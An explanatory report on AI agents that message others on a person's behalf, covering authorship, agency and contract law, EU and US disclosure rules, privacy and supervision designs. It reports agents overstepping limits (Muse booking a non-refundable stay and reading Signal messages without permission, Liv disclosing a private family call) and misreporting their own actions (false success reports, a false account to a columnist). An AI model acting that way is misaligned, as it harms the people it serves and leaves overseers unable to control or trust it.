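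That benefits anyone who struggles to say what they mean. But people can prefer a text without feeling that they wrote it, just as they can think a birthday card expresses their feelings perfectly without feeling like its author. The writers had also edited the AI's paragraph, which may have made it feel more like theirs. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers felt more in control when suggestions were closer to their own voice.

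With an agent, the person no longer edits the message, and their sense of ownership probably depends on how things turn out. Matt Robb did not want to own "Yep I'm here!", but someone whose agent charms a new client may be happy to take the credit. Praise can be uncomfortable too. If Tom tells Maya that her note cheered him up during a bad week, she must either accept thanks for something she did not write or admit that she has never read it.

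### What people gain

For people who find communication frightening or slow, the message they would write unaided may be a poor standard of comparison, because without an agent they might send a worse message or none at all.

The best documented effect is on anxiety, though the evidence comes from interviews. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle personal relationships. Several said it helped them get past shyness. A car technician felt embarrassed asking people for help, as if he owed them a favour, but did not feel this way with AI. Others liked that they could repeat a question without annoying anyone, and said that talking through a quarrel with AI calmed them before they faced the other person. The clone interviews suggest a similar relief, since some participants liked the idea of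 taking a break from social media without seeming to ignore their friends.

The relief an agent gives a socially anxious person can become avoidance. Therapists usually treat social anxiety by helping people face feared situations gradually, and an agent that declines every invitation takes away that practice. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants worried that they would lose their communication skills if they used a clone for a long time. A person who has an agent make the first phone call to a doctor, and then goes to the appointment, still gets some practice, unlike someone who uses an agent to avoid speaking to anyone.

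People who write in a second language often come across as blunter, duller or less competent than they are, so an AI-assisted message can be closer than their own draft to the self they would present in their first language. Maya, with her basic Spanish, could use an agent to be as funny with a colleague in Madrid as she is at home. But she would have trouble noticing if a message was too familiar, so she has more reason than a fluent speaker to want a translation before it is sent. And if the colleague phones, he will expect her to speak fluent Spanish. The AI may also shift her writing towards its default cultural style, as it did for the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. A Chinese teacher told Wan and Hwang, though, that ChatGPT's directness, which she saw as Western, helped her avoid misunderstandings.

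People who cannot rely on speech, for instance because of motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy, probably have the most to gain. Many use a communication aid that speaks aloud what they type or select, sometimes with their eyes. This can be so slow that the conversation moves on before they finish a sentence. Software that turns a few selected words into a full reply could let someone interrupt, tease a friend or answer a question before a relative answers it for them. AI may give these users more control over how others see them, because the realistic alternative is often another person speaking for them.

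The same slowness makes mistakes harder to correct. A person who selects letters with their eyes may let a wrong sentence stand because correcting it takes too long, while someone who speaks easily could correct it in seconds. People around them may also assume that a fluent, cheerful reply reflects their actual mood. Offering several short replies instead of a single finished one would give them more control over what they say. The agent would then still be assisting them rather than speaking for them, and the gain in speed would still be large.

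### Taking advice but writing one's own message

Wan and Hwang's interviewees used AI in a way that might keep some of these benefits without the losses. They asked it to interpret a situation or suggest an approach, and then usually wrote or said the words themselves, which Wan and Hwang call AI-guided communication. The interviewees preferred this with family, friends and partners, and were readier to let AI write the words at work, where they mainly wanted to be polite and avoid errors.

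One woman had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and her parents' reaction felt like blame to her. The AI suggested that they were worried. She later explained her feelings to them herself, and they were understanding. She has told them more about her life since. A blind man wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused to let him, and he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared for his safety in the crowd and thought the grief would overwhelm him. He said this made him more willing to talk to them and brought them closer.

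Because these people do their own talking, they can learn from how the conversation goes. Most felt that they had become better communicators, and some said they had absorbed the AI's approach, such as acknowledging the other person's good intentions before disagreeing. They were also less bothered by someone else using AI this way than the experiments on AI-written messages would suggest, and most took it as a sign of effort. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. But everyone in the study had used AI for such advice, so they were likely to judge it kindly. Wan and Hwang also did not interview the people the participants talked to.

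AI can still influence what people say when they write their own messages. In the co-writing experiments, opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words, and the AI affected which topics people raised in their own sentences. Relationship advice from an AI could influence people in the same way, with higher stakes. The AI had only one side of each family's story, and its charitable reading of the parents could have been wrong. A few interviewees also thought that its tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems instead of solving them.

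Some interviewees also had doubts about who they were. The woman who had lost her money felt that AI made her seem a better communicator than she was, and asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether people would accept her without it. Another interviewee worried about losing what made them distinctive if everyone took the same advice.

The people who felt AI had most improved their relationships tended to use it less over time. Some wanted to avoid becoming dependent on it, while others said they could now manage similar situations alone. When an agent handles the conversation, the person it represents gets no practice and so is unlikely to learn to manage without it.

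## Who is responsible for what the agent says, and must its role be disclosed?

Maya may learn little about herself from a message her agent sends, but the recipient can still hold her to it. If the agent offers Tom dinner next month, he will expect it. What kind of thing an agent is determines whether he should expect it from Maya and whether he should have been told that software made the offer.

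On the instrument view, Maya's agent is a tool and its words are her own. On the representative view, it acts for her much as a secretary would, so it must disclose that role and do only what she has authorized. On the restrictive view, it may tell people what Maya knows or thinks, but it must never speak as her or commit her to anything.

### Instrument, representative or neither

Supporters of the instrument view can point out that it usually matters little who chose the words. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's promise has made that promise, and someone who signs a printed condolence card has sent condolences. Neither has to name the writer, because people adopt words by using them. The view also protects the audience because it always holds a person responsible, so Maya can't escape a promise by blaming her software.

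This fits assistance better than delegation, because the minister has read the speech. But people can also adopt words in advance. An employer who gives a clerk a stamp of her signature stands behind the letters the clerk stamps. That seems fair for the sort of letter she expected. Maya had no idea the agent would mention her operation, so it is harder to see how she adopted those words.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, supports the representative view. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this law with how computer scientists think about software agents. Both fields have to deal with incomplete instructions. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, plus whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. In one example, a principal wants a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most $100 but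 names no courier. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 service over a $75 one that has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded this authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

A representative also normally reveals who the principal is, so that other people can decide whether to deal with that person. Tom would then get a message in the name of Maya's agent, and he could discount its tone and ask for Maya when something mattered. The weakness of this arrangement is that software can't lose money or face prosecution, which is part of why human agents take care. Somebody else has to pay, and the user and the company will each have reasons to think it should be the other.

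Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, take the restrictive view. They describe "twin agents", which represent a person's expertise and way of thinking to colleagues while that person is away. They write that a twin agent "should never impersonate that person or commit actions on their behalf", which rules out the perfect imitation that a clone's developer would consider a success.

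Andersson and Elmqvist state this rule more than they argue for it, but their account of how colleagues come to doubt an agent gives a reason for it. Suppose Priya asks Maya's twin agent whether Maya supports a new supplier, and the answer surprises her. The agent's information about Maya may be incomplete, Priya may know Maya's opinions less well than she thought, or the model's answer may be made up. Priya can't tell which, and she can't easily learn when to distrust the agent because she rarely finds out what Maya really thought. If the agent can also make promises, Priya may rely on a commitment that nobody meant to make, and she gains a claim on Maya's time without Maya knowing. Andersson and Elmqvist developed this account while designing a simulated workplace and haven't yet tested it on real colleagues.

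### When is a digital duplicate permissible?

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed conditions that could help to decide between these views case by case. In *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024), they discussed partial and at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people. AI clones clearly qualify, and so, at a stretch, does an agent that writes as its user. They argued that creating and using a duplicate is permissible when five conditions hold:

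- The person it copies has given informed consent to its creation and its continued use.
- It does at least some good.
- Other people who deal with it know what it is.
- Someone has taken appropriate steps to limit the risks.
- Nothing about the situation calls for the person's real, authentic presence.

Danaher and Nyholm meant these as minimal conditions that people with different moral views could accept. The requirement that others know what they are dealing with rules out using the agent as an undisclosed instrument. The requirement about authentic presence is a partial concession to the restrictive view, but it applies only on some occasions, and people will disagree about which ones.

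### An apology, a sale and a dating chat

Suppose Maya forgets to send Tom a file, he misses a deadline, and her agent reads his annoyed email before she does. On the instrument view, if the agent writes that she is terribly sorry and it was all her fault, Maya has apologised. But an apology expresses regret for something one did, and Maya doesn't yet know that she did anything. The agent has admitted fault for her, whether she would have been mortified or would have thought that Tom had asked for the file far too late.

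A representative could write that Maya has asked it to pass on her apologies, provided she had. Tom could believe that and still wonder why she didn't tell him herself, and the experiments on AI-written apologies suggest he would think less of her. On the restrictive view, the agent would write only that Maya hasn't seen his email yet and that it has marked the email as urgent. The apology would then come an hour or two later, but from Maya, the only one who can mean it. The restrictive view seems right for anything more serious than a slow reply, and Danaher and Nyholm's condition about authentic presence also supports it.

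Someone buying a second-hand keyboard wants to know whether it works and whether the seller will stick to the price; the seller's feelings don't matter. Under the instrument view, the seller has to honour whatever the agent agreed. This suits the buyer better than the seller, as Matt Robb found when Muse accepted a low offer and invited a stranger to his building. The restrictive view would have prevented this, but an agent that can never accept an offer saves a seller much less work. An openly declared representative looks best here. It could tell buyers that it can agree a price but that the seller has to confirm any visit, so both sides would know the limits of its authority.

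The main purpose of messages in a dating chat is to show what someone is like. If an agent writes two weeks of quick, affectionate jokes, the match who enjoys them gets a false idea of the person they will meet. Holding that person responsible for the jokes doesn't give them the sense of humour the match liked. A declared agent could still check whether two people live in the same city, want children or are free on Friday, as a matchmaker might. Once the conversation turns to flirting or confiding, disclosing the agent is honest but gives the match little reason to keep reading. Without disclosure, the match may also be telling a company's software things they meant for one person. The use of agents on MoltMatch was no secret, but Jack Luo had never agreed to have a dating profile, so his failed the condition of consent.

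The views fit some of these cases better than others because the audiences rely on different things. The keyboard's buyer relies on a commitment, which one person can make through another. Tom and the match want to know what somebody feels or is like, and an agent can report those feelings or traits but cannot have them on that person's behalf.

### More blame than credit

Principals who accept responsibility for everything their agents write may take on more blame than credit. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that people who use AI to produce text deserve less credit for good results than blame for bad ones. Credit usually depends on skill or effort, and the AI has supplied much of both. But people can deserve blame for carelessness alone, such as publishing a false claim without checking it.

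Their argument concerned assistance, but delegation probably widens the gap between credit and blame. If Maya's agent comforts a grieving colleague well, she deserves little credit, because all she did was pay for the agent. But if it makes a tasteless joke about the funeral, she is to blame for letting a program write to a grieving person without checking the message. Telling the colleague that she didn't write it would be more an admission of that fault than an excuse.

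Some of the same researchers later studied credit and blame, again for AI assistance. In *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced helpful or harmful text. Users generally received more credit for helpful text when the model had been personalised on their own earlier writing than when they used a standard model. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. A principal whose agent has learned from her emails may therefore regain some credit for helpful messages, but she shouldn't expect less blame for harmful ones.

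### Who chose the restaurant?

How much blame principals deserve also depends on what they told the agent to do, which other people may be unable to find out. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a real case of this problem. Borges built an agent called Liv and gave it a phone number, a credit card and access to his email and calendar. He added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with about 15 to 20 people in total, where it took part for two months. Twelve of those people later answered written questions about it.

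Liv wrote under its own name, so group members knew which messages came from the agent. According to Borges and Gill, they still couldn't tell whether Borges had just asked for a message, a standing instruction had prompted it, or Liv had acted on its own initiative. In one group, Borges told Liv to agree on a venue with the others and tell him afterwards, and it completed the booking without his review. In another, he announced that Liv had organised lunches "completely independently". Liv replied that he had given it a credit card and Gmail access, and "the rest was natural consequence".

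A friend who disliked the restaurant would not have known whom to complain to. If Borges had asked for that restaurant, the choice was his. If the agent was following a standing instruction, he may have worded it too loosely or forgotten to withdraw it. If it had no instruction, his mistake was to give it a credit card with too little supervision, and the developers of its software may share the fault. In each case, the group sees the same message from the same contact. Borges and Gill point out that this gives a principal a convenient excuse, "that was Liv, not me", which nobody else can check. Honest principals may also be unable to prove that the excuse is true.

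One member posed as Borges to get the agent to act for him. The attempt failed because the agent compared the message's metadata with the claimed identity. If it had succeeded, the group would have seen an ordinary message from Liv and probably held Borges responsible for the result.

These cases are especially awkward for the representative view, because Liv was open about being an agent but the group still learned almost nothing about its mandate. The evidence is thin, however. Borges observed the members' uncertainty but did not test it. He also built the agent, belonged to the groups, coded the data alone and now sells a version of the product. People who disliked the idea enough to leave or refuse are missing from the study.

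### Does an agent's deal bind its user?

When money is involved, courts have to settle such questions, and they consider apparent authority as well as actual authority. According to FindLaw's *Legal Issues in Contracting on the Internet*, an agent has apparent authority when the principal's behaviour makes it reasonable for someone else to believe that the agent acts for the principal. Suppose a seller privately tells a human agent never to go below $80, and the agent sells for $70. The seller will usually have to honour the sale if the buyer had good reason to think the agent could set the price. The seller can then try to recover the $10 from the agent.

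Apparent authority assumes that the buyer knows there is an agent. When software writes from the seller's own account, American law reaches a similar result by treating the message as the seller's act. The main source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The commissioners' official comments describe an "electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it, and hold that person responsible for the results even if nobody reviewed the transaction. Two such agents can form a contract without either user knowing at the time. The Act also covers private sales, and the comments give the example of Alice selling Bob her car for $2,000 through an online auction.

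The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also applies in New York. It accepts contracts formed by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a software vendor, points out that Congress never specified what makes an action attributable.

In the late 1990s the commissioners were thinking of programs that reorder stock when it runs low, and they assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They also foresaw that AI might make agents autonomous, and left courts to adapt the definition if it did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's shopping agents can probably bind their users, which in legal terms is the instrument view.

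A user whose agent agrees to a bad price has few ways out. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a right to cancel when a system offered no chance to correct an error, but the model law gives that right only to individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A buyer who types 10 instead of 1 to Maya's selling agent might be able to cancel. If Maya's own agent makes the mistake, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is most likely to help her if the buyer had reason to know that something was wrong. A laptop priced at $1 might meet that test, but a price $100 below her secret minimum probably wouldn't, because it would look like an ordinary good deal to the buyer.

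Maya could try to recover her loss from the company behind the agent. The company's terms may well make her responsible for every transaction, though a court might refuse to enforce a clause that shifts all the risk to the user. She would have a stronger moral case if the agent had served the company instead of her. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450, and buys it for $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

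Businesses have had trouble passing blame to their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case is only a rough guide to personal agents, because an airline owes its customers more care than someone selling a keyboard owes a stranger.

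None of these rules covers the dinner that Maya's agent offered Tom. The model law applies to business, commercial and governmental dealings, and courts don't normally enforce social arrangements. If Maya never sets a date, Tom may think less of her, but he has no legal remedy.

### Disclosure laws in December 2026

A contract can bind the seller even if the buyer didn't know that software negotiated it. Separate laws determine whether anyone has to tell the buyer, and the European Union's go furthest. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their AI systems so that people are told they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers are those who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name.

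The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), under them, agents that manage correspondence, negotiate or make purchases must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* lists the same two requirements, which together come close to the representative view.

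The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. According to the Commission's summary, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the principal comes from the guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission distinguishes roughly between assistance and delegation. Article 50(1) doesn't apply to a message that a human has properly reviewed and sent. But a company can't avoid the duty to disclose just because a human could have stepped in. Someone who approves forty drafts a day without reading them has probably not properly reviewed them. The article also doesn't cover traditional out-of-office replies, or exchanges between two agents whose output isn't meant to reach a person.

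Maya would break no rule in the AI Act if her agent passed itself off as her to a friend. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. The European Commission expects the provider to keep everyone informed, regardless of who is using the system, so a company probably couldn't offer Maya a switch to turn the notice off. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Act also requires AI-generated text to carry machine-readable marks, which Tom wouldn't see. Systems already on the market in August have until 2 December to comply with this requirement.

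The rules are harder to apply to agents that people assemble themselves. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, but the makers of free components are. Someone like Luo, who connects a downloaded tool to a commercial model, may not realise that anybody has to add a notice.

American state laws are much narrower. California's bot law forbids people to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A seller who uses a bot to avoid haggling may have no such intention. The law also covers only accounts whose activity is all or almost all automated, which excludes most accounts that a person shares with an agent.

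Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. It also requires members of licensed professions to disclose it without being asked in some high-risk situations. Maine forbids using AI in trade in ways that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer receives clear notice. New York and California regulate companion chatbots, but those laws protect the chatbot's user, not someone who receives messages from another person's agent.

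The table shows how these laws would apply to an agent that writes to a person without review.

| Law | In force since | Who must disclose | Apology to a friend | Private sale | Dating chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | The agent's provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California bot law | July 2019 | Whoever uses the bot | No | Only with intent to deceive, from an almost wholly automated account | No |
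| Utah AI law | May 2024 | Businesses if asked, some professionals unasked | No | No, unless the seller trades regularly | No |
| Maine chatbot law | September 2025 | Whoever uses AI in trade with consumers | No | Probably not, unless the seller is in business | No |

An American who receives an apology from a friend's agent therefore has no right under these state laws to know that software wrote it. A European has that right but must rely on the company that made the agent to comply.

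### Other people's photos and secrets

Disclosure laws protect the person who reads a message, but do little for the people it is about or those whose emails and photos the agent went through before writing it. Maya can authorise her agent to use her own secrets but not to reveal Tom's, because she had no right to reveal them herself.

In one of Liv's groups, a mother posted a picture of her baby and was hurt that the agent didn't react. She had agreed to have the agent in the group, but nobody had told her that it could store the picture in a memory that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill conclude that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to let it process what people post. They suggest that members pictured something like ChatGPT, where any memory belongs to the person talking to it. They note that OpenAI keeps personal memory out of ChatGPT's group chats,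 which avoids part of the problem.

The researchers' own consent process had the same gap. Their original form covered members' answers to the questions but not the use of their chat messages, so they had to ask 13 people for consent again. They showed the mother the passages about her, and she approved them.

Information can also travel from the principal's private life into the group. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv replied that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. Nobody had authorised Liv to mention the call, and the relatives on it had no say. Other members tried to get gossip out of the agent, but it refused.

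In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much of what an agent reads, including Tom's emails and any photo that shows his face. It exempts individuals who handle such data for purely personal or household purposes, but not the companies that provide the means to do so. Tom would probably have no GDPR claim against Maya for letting an agent read his messages, though he could have one against the company that runs the agent. Maya could lose the exemption if her agent put a group photo on a public dating profile. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice denied the exemption to a Swedish woman who had written about fellow parish workers on a public website.

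The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection is more scattered. People can sue over the publication of private facts, but usually only if the facts reached the public at large. An agent that told Priya about Tom's divorce would not normally meet that test, even if Priya was the colleague Tom most wanted to keep it from. Copyright helps in a few cases. The writer of a letter keeps the copyright even though the recipient owns the paper, so Tom could object if an agent published his emails. But copyright protects only his wording, so the agent could still tell everyone about the divorce in its own words.

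## How can people keep control of how an agent presents them?

The law mostly deals with what an agent has already said. Once Tom has heard about Maya's operation, or a stranger has reached Matt Robb's building, a legal remedy does little for the principal's image. To prevent such messages, people have to decide in advance how closely to supervise their agents.

Maya could supervise her agent in four ways. She could approve every message before the agent sends it. She could set fixed limits, such as never mentioning her health. She could have the agent ask her only when a lot is at stake or her wishes are unclear. Or she could let it act alone and read a log afterwards. Approving every message turns delegation back into assistance, provided that she reads what she approves. With the other three, the agent sends some messages that she hasn't seen.

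### What Muse and Dots offer

Both products let users combine these arrangements. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and users can let it read their mail but not send it. A separate program called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval, as Axios reported.

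According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set their preferences in Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that purchases through Wallet, a payment feature, need the user's approval.

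| Arrangement | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every message | Asks before sending email; users can turn off prompts for Marketplace messages | Users choose what a dot does on its own |
| Fixed limits | Read-only access to email; permissions for a single task, service or period | Custom Rules; users choose which apps to connect |
| Asking when it matters | Sentinel passes some actions to the user | A separate check before a dot acts; approval for Wallet purchases |
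| Reading a log | Audit trail of past and planned actions | Users can review a dot's work |

These are mostly the companies' own descriptions. Users can also easily give up the protection, as Robb did when he chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. Before a connected app acts in ChatGPT, the user can approve that one action, approve future low-risk actions on the same account or, for some personal accounts, always allow actions of that kind. A user who is tired of prompts can therefore turn off almost all of them with a single tap.

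### Approving every message

Approving each draft lets Maya catch errors she never thought to forbid. If the agent offers Tom dinner next month, she can see the offer before it goes out. But she has to keep checking drafts all day, and the agent loses much of its speed because it can't send anything until she looks.

An experiment on voice calls measured how demanding this kind of attention is. In *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025) had 18 pairs of people discuss fictional student profiles over Zoom. One person in each pair, the user, also had to do arithmetic during the call. In one conversation, the user spoke unaided. In another, an agent did all the talking for the user, who could neither follow the call nor interrupt. In a shared version, the agent talked whenever the user didn't, and the user could listen, read a live transcript and cut in at any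 time. The agent decided what to say in both versions that used it, so the experiment tested delegation with and without supervision.

The agent spoke in the user's real voice, using clips that software had cut from a recording of an earlier, similar conversation. When the partner seemed about to finish speaking, the software found the ten clips closest in meaning to what the partner had just said, and a language model chose one that fitted the conversation. The agent also played an occasional "uh-huh". The partners learned about the agent and the arithmetic only at the end.

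Users did better at the arithmetic when the agent handled the whole call, though they worried about losing control. When they shared the call with the agent, they lost much of that gain because they were listening closely to check that it said what they would have said. The conversations were about equally long and good in all three versions, and the partners coped well with the agent's imperfections.

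Supervising the agent was a burden for users, and their partners hardly noticed the difference. Supervision may still be useful, though. The profiles were fictional, so the agent had nothing private to reveal and no promises to make, and a partner can enjoy a call but still get the wrong idea of the user. Email should also be easier to supervise than a live call, because users can read a draft when they have time.

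People can review a draft and still miss what is wrong with it. In the study of agents' drafts mentioned earlier, people with positive attitudes to AI failed to notice harmful privacy leaks. Takano also missed many errors when reviewing AI-written résumés. Leaks may be especially easy to miss because nothing in the text looks like an error. "She is still recovering from her operation" is true, kind and well written, and Maya would notice the leak only if she considered who would read it.

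### What forty messages a day would cost

An example with invented numbers shows what Maya gains by spending time reviewing her agent's drafts. Suppose the agent sends 40 messages a day and 2% of them would damage her image or reveal something private. Without review, it sends 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 damaging messages a day. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to read a draft and catches 70% of the damaging ones.

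If she reads every draft, she misses 30% of the 0.8 damaging messages a day, so 0.24 still go out. If she reads only the ten riskiest drafts, and these contain half of the damaging messages, she catches 70% of those 0.4, or 0.28, and the other 0.52 go out.

| What Maya reads | Damaging messages sent per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | None |
| The 10 riskiest drafts | 0.52 | 3 min 20 s |
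| All 40 drafts | 0.24 | 13 min 20 s |

Even if she reads all 40 drafts, a damaging message goes out about every four days. Reading the ten risky drafts first takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Reading the other 30 takes ten more minutes but prevents only as many damaging messages, because each group contains the same number of them.

The calculation assumes that Maya reads the fortieth draft as carefully as the first, so it leaves out the reflexive approval that Meta's executives warned about. If reading all 40 drafts made her so careless that she caught only 35% of the damaging ones, 0.52 damaging drafts a day would still go out. That result would be no better than if she had read ten drafts carefully, and it would take her four times as long.

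### Asking only when it matters

Reading ten drafts instead of 40 works only if the agent, or a program like Sentinel, can pick the right ten, which requires it to detect high stakes and its own uncertainty. Ten drafts chosen at random would contain a quarter of the damaging messages, so reading them would still leave 0.66 damaging messages a day.

High stakes can be hard to recognise in an ordinary chat message, as in Robb's sale. Doubt is even harder to recognise, because an agent that misunderstands its principal may not register any. Nothing suggests that Muse was uncertain when it wrote "Yep I'm here!" Cheng and colleagues' system signalled doubt by changing the colour of the user's screen when the agent could find no suitable reply. Users of the shared version kept listening anyway, so they evidently did not rely on the signal to know when they were needed.

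Users' complaints give some idea of how agents get this wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The agent took a consequential step without asking in 276 cases, and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81.

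Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts. The users rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5 on average. This suggests that designers should let agents err on the side of asking. But each participant judged a single incident, and a question that seems harmless once may be exhausting the tenth time, which is when people stop reading before they approve.

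Muse has reportedly acted without asking even when the stakes were obvious. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta called the incidents in the posts isolated. It said that many were hallucinations, meaning things the model had made up, and that it had fixed them.

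### Setting limits in advance

Fixed limits take no time once set, and they apply as well to the fortieth message as to the first. Suppose half of Maya's damaging messages would break a rule she could have written, and her agent follows such rules nine times out of ten. That would leave 0.44 damaging messages a day, fewer than if she read the ten riskiest drafts.

In Takano's résumé test, too, a rule forbidding unsupported claims removed more of them than human review did. Such a rule is unusually easy to write, however, because it applies to every applicant. People find it much harder to say in advance what they want kept private, and a simple rule can be too broad, as a ban on mentioning Maya's health would be.

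An agent may also break a rule it has been given. Ignoring an explicit instruction accounted for 13.0% of the failures in the Reddit posts, more than any other category except continuing without making progress. The share of failures in the broader category, not following instructions and plans, fell from about 31% in the first month to 21% in the last. Newer models may follow instructions better, but people may also have started to complain more about other things.

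A limit is more reliable when the agent can't break it. Muse can't send an email if Maya has given it read-only access, and an agent that has never seen her calendar can't mention the operation. But the limit has to cover every way the agent could get the information. Constantin reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse could read push notifications on Android phones by default, and these can show the text of a message.

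Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. Muse read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone, and through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Someone who had never connected Signal to Muse could reasonably have assumed that Muse couldn't read their Signal messages, but they could have been wrong on the Android phone and the Mac.

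### Reading the log afterwards

A log helps the principal repair the damage from a message and stop the agent from doing the same thing again, but it doesn't prevent the message from going out. How much it helps depends on when the principal reads it. Robb could have used a log to cancel the visit only if he had read it before the buyer set out.

Reviewing messages after the agent sends them also saves less time than it seems to. If Maya reads all 40 messages in full at the end of the day, she still spends 13 minutes on them, so the main gain over approving them beforehand is that her agent doesn't have to wait for her. To save reading time, she has to rely on a summary, which may be wrong if the agent writes it.

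Agents misreported their own actions in 679 (10.3%) of the 6,623 failures in the Reddit posts. One user's agent had to update 15 files and reported success, but had left one unchanged. Similarly, Maya's agent might report that it had declined an invitation when it never sent the message, leaving the host expecting her.

The one-tenth figure is a share of the failures that people chose to describe on Reddit, not of everything agents do. Most of the posts came from communities with a strong interest in programming, and people tend to post about experiences that annoyed or surprised them. How often a category appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how many of the 73 users had experienced it. The figure may understate misreporting in one way, because users can complain only about the false reports they discover.

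People may also miss the worst errors. On average, the 73 users expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. This may be partly because a failure seems more serious if it can go unnoticed. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of private information said it had happened to them. Such exposure may be rare, or users may seldom find out about it.

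Questioning Muse didn't help Jason Aten, the *Inc.* columnist who said he had not given it access to his messages. Muse had suggested turning his conversation with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones into a column, and had pointed out a message from his editor about a column due on Monday. When Aten questioned the agent, it gave him a false account of what it had done, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

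Manton Reece, a software developer, thought Muse had clearly made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), Reece describes writing a test program that tried to open the Messages database on a Mac. The operating system blocked the program because it did not have full disk access. This result fits Meta's account, reported by Сизов in *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (2026), that Muse needs both full disk access and a Messages connector.

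Reece tested only database access, though. Reuters later found a screen-reading route for Signal that does not depend on database access, but it is unclear whether this explains what happened to Aten. Reece believed that Muse does not read the database without permission, but still thought it would be very hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

A useful log therefore has to be independent of the agent's own account. Mittal and colleagues recommend evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots or short video replays. Meta says that Muse's audit trail shows everything the agent has done. For messages, the sent folder is already a decent independent record, since it contains the words that Tom received. But it can't show what the agent read, which is what Aten wanted to know.

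### Which decisions suit which arrangement

Approval makes most sense for messages that are supposed to show what the principal feels, such as apologies and condolences, and for the first message to someone whose opinion matters, because strangers have little else to judge by. Most people write so few of these messages that reviewing them takes a minute or two a day. In many cases it would be better not to delegate them. In the study of managers described earlier, most did not delegate sensitive subjects such as bullying.

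Fixed limits suit private information, preferably limits on what the agent can read. Reading a log afterwards won't help, because nobody can make Tom forget about the operation. Approval works only if Maya spots the problem in a sentence that is true and friendly. Limits on access are also the best protection for other people's secrets, since Tom has no chance to approve anything.

An agent should have a limit on prices and should ask the person before making promises. A seller can set a minimum price in advance, and software outside the model could check each offer against it. But the seller can't say in advance whether they will be home at nine o'clock on a particular evening, so the agent should ask before it agrees to a visit. Robb eventually gave Muse this rule.

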